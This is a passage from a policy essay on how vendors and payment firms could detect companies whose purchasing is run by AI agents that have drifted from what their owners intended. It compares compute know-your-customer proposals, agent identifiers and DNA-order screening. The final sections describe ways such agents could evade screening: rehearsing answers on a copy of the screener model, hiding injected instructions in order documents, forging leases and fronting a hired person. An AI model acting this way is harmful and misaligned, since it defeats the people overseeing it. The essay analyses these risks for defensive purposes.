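| Its purchases also don't fit the business | 4 | About 6,000 | About 1 in 1,500 |
| The provider also can't reach a responsible person | 3 | About 30 | 1 in 11 |

After two tests, the provider has 33 accounts left, which one employee could investigate in a couple of months. Narrowing the list to those 33 takes much more work, because about 6,000 calls at ten minutes each take 1,000 hours, or 125 working days.

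The fourth drifted account drops out of the table because a director answered the phone. That isn't a failure, since the director now knows about the purchases and can stop them. Clearing a real diverter is always a mistake in export screening, but with an AI-run buyer the inquiry itself may fix the problem.

The result depends heavily on how many honest customers are hard to reach. Small-business owners go on holiday, ignore unknown callers and let their registered details go out of date. If the provider failed to reach 5 percent of the honest customers it called instead of 0.5 percent, its final alarms would cover about 300 honest accounts and three drifted ones, so only 1 percent would be real. If the rate stayed at 0.5 percent but 50 accounts had drifted instead of five, half the final alarms would be real. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, because nobody has measured how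 often purchasing drifts.

### Proposals for customer checks

Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government require companies that provide large amounts of AI computing to check their customers, much as banks do. A provider would identify a customer's directors and the people who ultimately own or control it, ask in general terms what the computing was for, and watch for use that didn't match. It would report customers that fitted a high-risk profile set by the government, which might include an unclear source of funding or ties to a country of concern.

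They also consider AI customers in a footnote. They imagine an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing power to copy itself, and they recommend making sure that anyone who gets computing power is a legitimate legal entity. This might stop an AI system that opened an account under an invented name, but it wouldn't stop the packaging firm's agents, because the firm is a legitimate legal entity with real directors.

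The proposal would miss the firm for two other reasons. Egan and Heim suggested a threshold of roughly the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which they estimated cost about $50 million, and the firm in the example spends $3.5 million a year. They also excluded running finished models, which is probably most of what an AI-run buyer would do. Shell companies would also be a problem. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US rule requiring companies to report their ownership would help, but FinCEN exempted US companies from it in March 2025.

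Heim and colleagues proposed a wider role for cloud providers. Providers would secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers told them, and cut off customers who broke the rules. They could report a customer only if they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, and only through formal channels that the government would have to create. The paper comes closer to the AI-run buyer when it lists the ability to "act with limited direct supervision" among the features that could trigger regulation of an AI system in use. But its definition of computing providers excludes services offering ready-made models, so a firm that only subscribed to an agent would not be a customer under the scheme.

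Privacy is the main objection to both proposals. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse such powers, and note that in 2022 the US government ordered Microsoft under a surveillance law to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. They argue that the checks would concern only a few large companies building the most advanced AI. That is a reasonable defence of their scheme, but it doesn't apply to a search for AI-run buyers, which would have to include ordinary businesses.

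### Identifying the agent

Other researchers want to attach the identity to the agent itself. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that would link an action to a particular agent, its user, its developer and the company that runs it. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposed a separate identifier for each running copy of a system, and described this as most justified when AI systems make financial transactions or contact real people.

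*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a company in which agents do most of the work of employees. At least one human would be able to answer for each agent's actions, and anyone dealing with the company, or a mediator, could find out who. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it when necessary, much as internet providers identify a user in a criminal investigation. *How to Count AIs* (2026) also argues for tying the actions of AI systems to the people behind them, and compares this to banks' customer checks.

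Such a system would be most useful to a vendor for finding somebody to call, but it wouldn't show whether that person was paying attention. Every agent at the packaging firm could carry a valid identifier linked to a director who hadn't read a purchasing report in months. Attackers could also steal identifiers, and the organisations that certify agents may do it badly. Chan and colleagues cite TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy practices. One researcher found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

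The payment industry is further along, because merchants need to know whether an unfamiliar program has permission to spend a customer's money. Visa and Mastercard had both launched tools for this by October 2025, according to Digital Commerce 360's *visa mastercard both launch agentic ai payments tools* (2025). In Visa's system, a verified agent gives the merchant a digital signature. The signature is backed by a link between the agent, an authenticated person or business, and the limits of the agent's authority (PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar — and Safe*). Visa also vets the AI companies it works with, which it calls "Know Your Agent" (Visa's *Security and Trust*). In its developer guide, Mastercard tells merchants to test that their systems reject purchases outside what the customer authorised.

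These checks should catch stolen agents and agents that overspend. Drift is harder to catch, because the agent may stay within its limits. Mastercard concedes in its marketing material that an agent's credentials can be valid "but still misaligned with intent". *RAILS* makes the same point with the example of an agent that has permission, pays an honest merchant and receives what it ordered, but ordered the wrong thing. If the packaging firm's directors set a generous limit and stopped reviewing the agent's purchases, every purchase would pass the checks.

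One of the five checks that *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends is closer to what a vendor needs. It covers who can pause an agent, revoke its authority or fix problems. Payment firms could build on this by making an agent's authority expire every three months unless a person renewed it. The packaging firm's agents would then lose the ability to pay if the directors really had stopped supervising them, even if no vendor had become suspicious. Directors might renew without reading anything, but a short list of the largest new vendors on the renewal screen would make that a little less likely.

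There is little evidence yet on whether any of these systems work. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said in a November update that it was too early to tell whether tools for identifying agents would be effective or practical at scale.

### The comparison with made-to-order DNA

Companies that make DNA to order already check both the order and the customer. Software compares the requested genetic sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. Staff check who the customer is and whether it has a legitimate use for the DNA. US government guidance from 2010 advised companies that couldn't resolve a concern to contact the FBI. The guidance was voluntary, but many of the largest suppliers belong to a consortium whose members agree to screen this way.

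The system has much of what a check on AI-run buyers would need. The suppliers are specialists who know what to look for and whom to call. A customer can try to evade it by ordering harmless-looking pieces from several companies, just as a company could rent a modest number of chips from each of five cloud providers.

DNA sellers can also screen the order itself, not just the customer. Part of a smallpox genome is a warning sign whoever orders it, but a rack of servers isn't dangerous in itself, so a seller of servers can only screen the customer. For items that are dangerous in anyone's hands, vendors should screen the order and not worry too much about whether a person or a program placed it. An AI-run buyer that ordered smallpox DNA would be flagged just as a terrorist would. The comparison with DNA sellers is least helpful for computing, which may be what an AI-run buyer wants most.

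### What a vendor would need before it could report

Export rules work because the law defines what the buyer must not do. No comparable law forbids a company to let AI systems run its purchasing, or to let that purchasing drift from what the company intended. The November 2026 rule on rented chips depends on where the customer has its headquarters, not on whether people control the company.

Legislators could, for example, forbid the sale of more than a set amount of AI computing to any organisation unless a named person had approved the purchase and could cancel it. This would be easier to check than "drift", which they could not sensibly ban because a vendor can't know what a customer's owners want. Like the Affiliates Rule, it would depend on a recorded fact rather than the buyer's intentions. It would also give dishonest buyers a reason to pay someone to be the named person.

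A vendor that couldn't reach the owners would need somewhere to send its report. If the packaging firm buys servers for a warehouse twenty miles away, the sale probably doesn't concern BIS, FinCEN or the police. The government would have to give one agency the job of reading these reports, with staff who could visit the warehouse, or the reports would go unread.

Reporting also carries legal risk. A cloud provider that told the government about a customer's lawful purchases might be breaking its contract. Legislators could protect vendors that report honestly, as they protect banks. But they should probably not penalise vendors for failing to report, because that would encourage vendors to file reports just to avoid the penalty.

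Finally, vendors would need to share information about customers, because the agents could spread their purchases so that each vendor saw only ordinary orders. US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other about customers, but Egan and Heim think this is solvable, since the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have said that companies can share information about cybersecurity threats. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. A cloud provider and a server maker could use it to discover that they had both flagged the same packaging firm.

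### Whether vendors should try

The best argument for relying on vendors is that an AI-run buyer has to get computing, equipment and physical work from somebody. The buyer's own monitoring may have failed, and if it runs its models on its own servers, no AI company can see what they are doing. Chan and colleagues suggest that reports from those who deal with such agents could provide some of the missing information. The buyer also has to deal with many vendors. If each of 50 vendors independently had a 3 percent chance of noticing something, the chance that at least one would notice is about 78 percent (1 − 0.97⁵⁰).

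The true figure would be lower, because most of the vendors would see much the same thing, an ordinary order and a prompt payment. Vendors who noticed something might also not act, and several might each assume that another had called. But the calls take little effort, and many would be worth making anyway to catch mistaken orders.

The best argument against vendor screening is that it works only on buyers that aren't trying to hide. Agents that had misunderstood their instructions would have no reason to conceal the warehouse. But agents that wanted to avoid attention could buy only what a packaging firm might need, set up a subsidiary with a more suitable business, or hire a person to answer the phone. A capable AI system could produce false leases like those alleged in the Super Micro case, and far more cheaply. Screening might then find the careless companies and miss the dangerous ones,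 while requiring thousands of honest customers to explain their purchases.

False reports are another problem. A company could use an AI system to write a convincing complaint about a rival and get the rival's cloud account frozen. Chan and colleagues recommend ways to filter out spurious reports, and suggest that linking each report to a verified identity might help. That would also discourage some honest people from reporting, particularly contractors who need the work.

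Vendors will probably use AI systems for much of the screening. This would remove one of the main limits on export screening, the cost of staff time. A program could compare every order with the customer's business, read the customer's website and ask detailed technical questions, even about a $50 part. The first test in the cloud provider's example would cost very little, and employees could spend their time on the calls.

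It would be risky to leave the calls to software as well. If the buyer and the vendor use the same model, the buyer's agents can test their answers on a copy of the screener until it accepts them. They could also hide instructions to the screener in an order document, an attack to which current AI systems are known to be vulnerable. And if the vendor's AI system asks for a responsible person and the buyer's AI system names one, the vendor still doesn't know whether any human is aware of the order. At least one employee should speak to the customer before a vendor ships a large server order.
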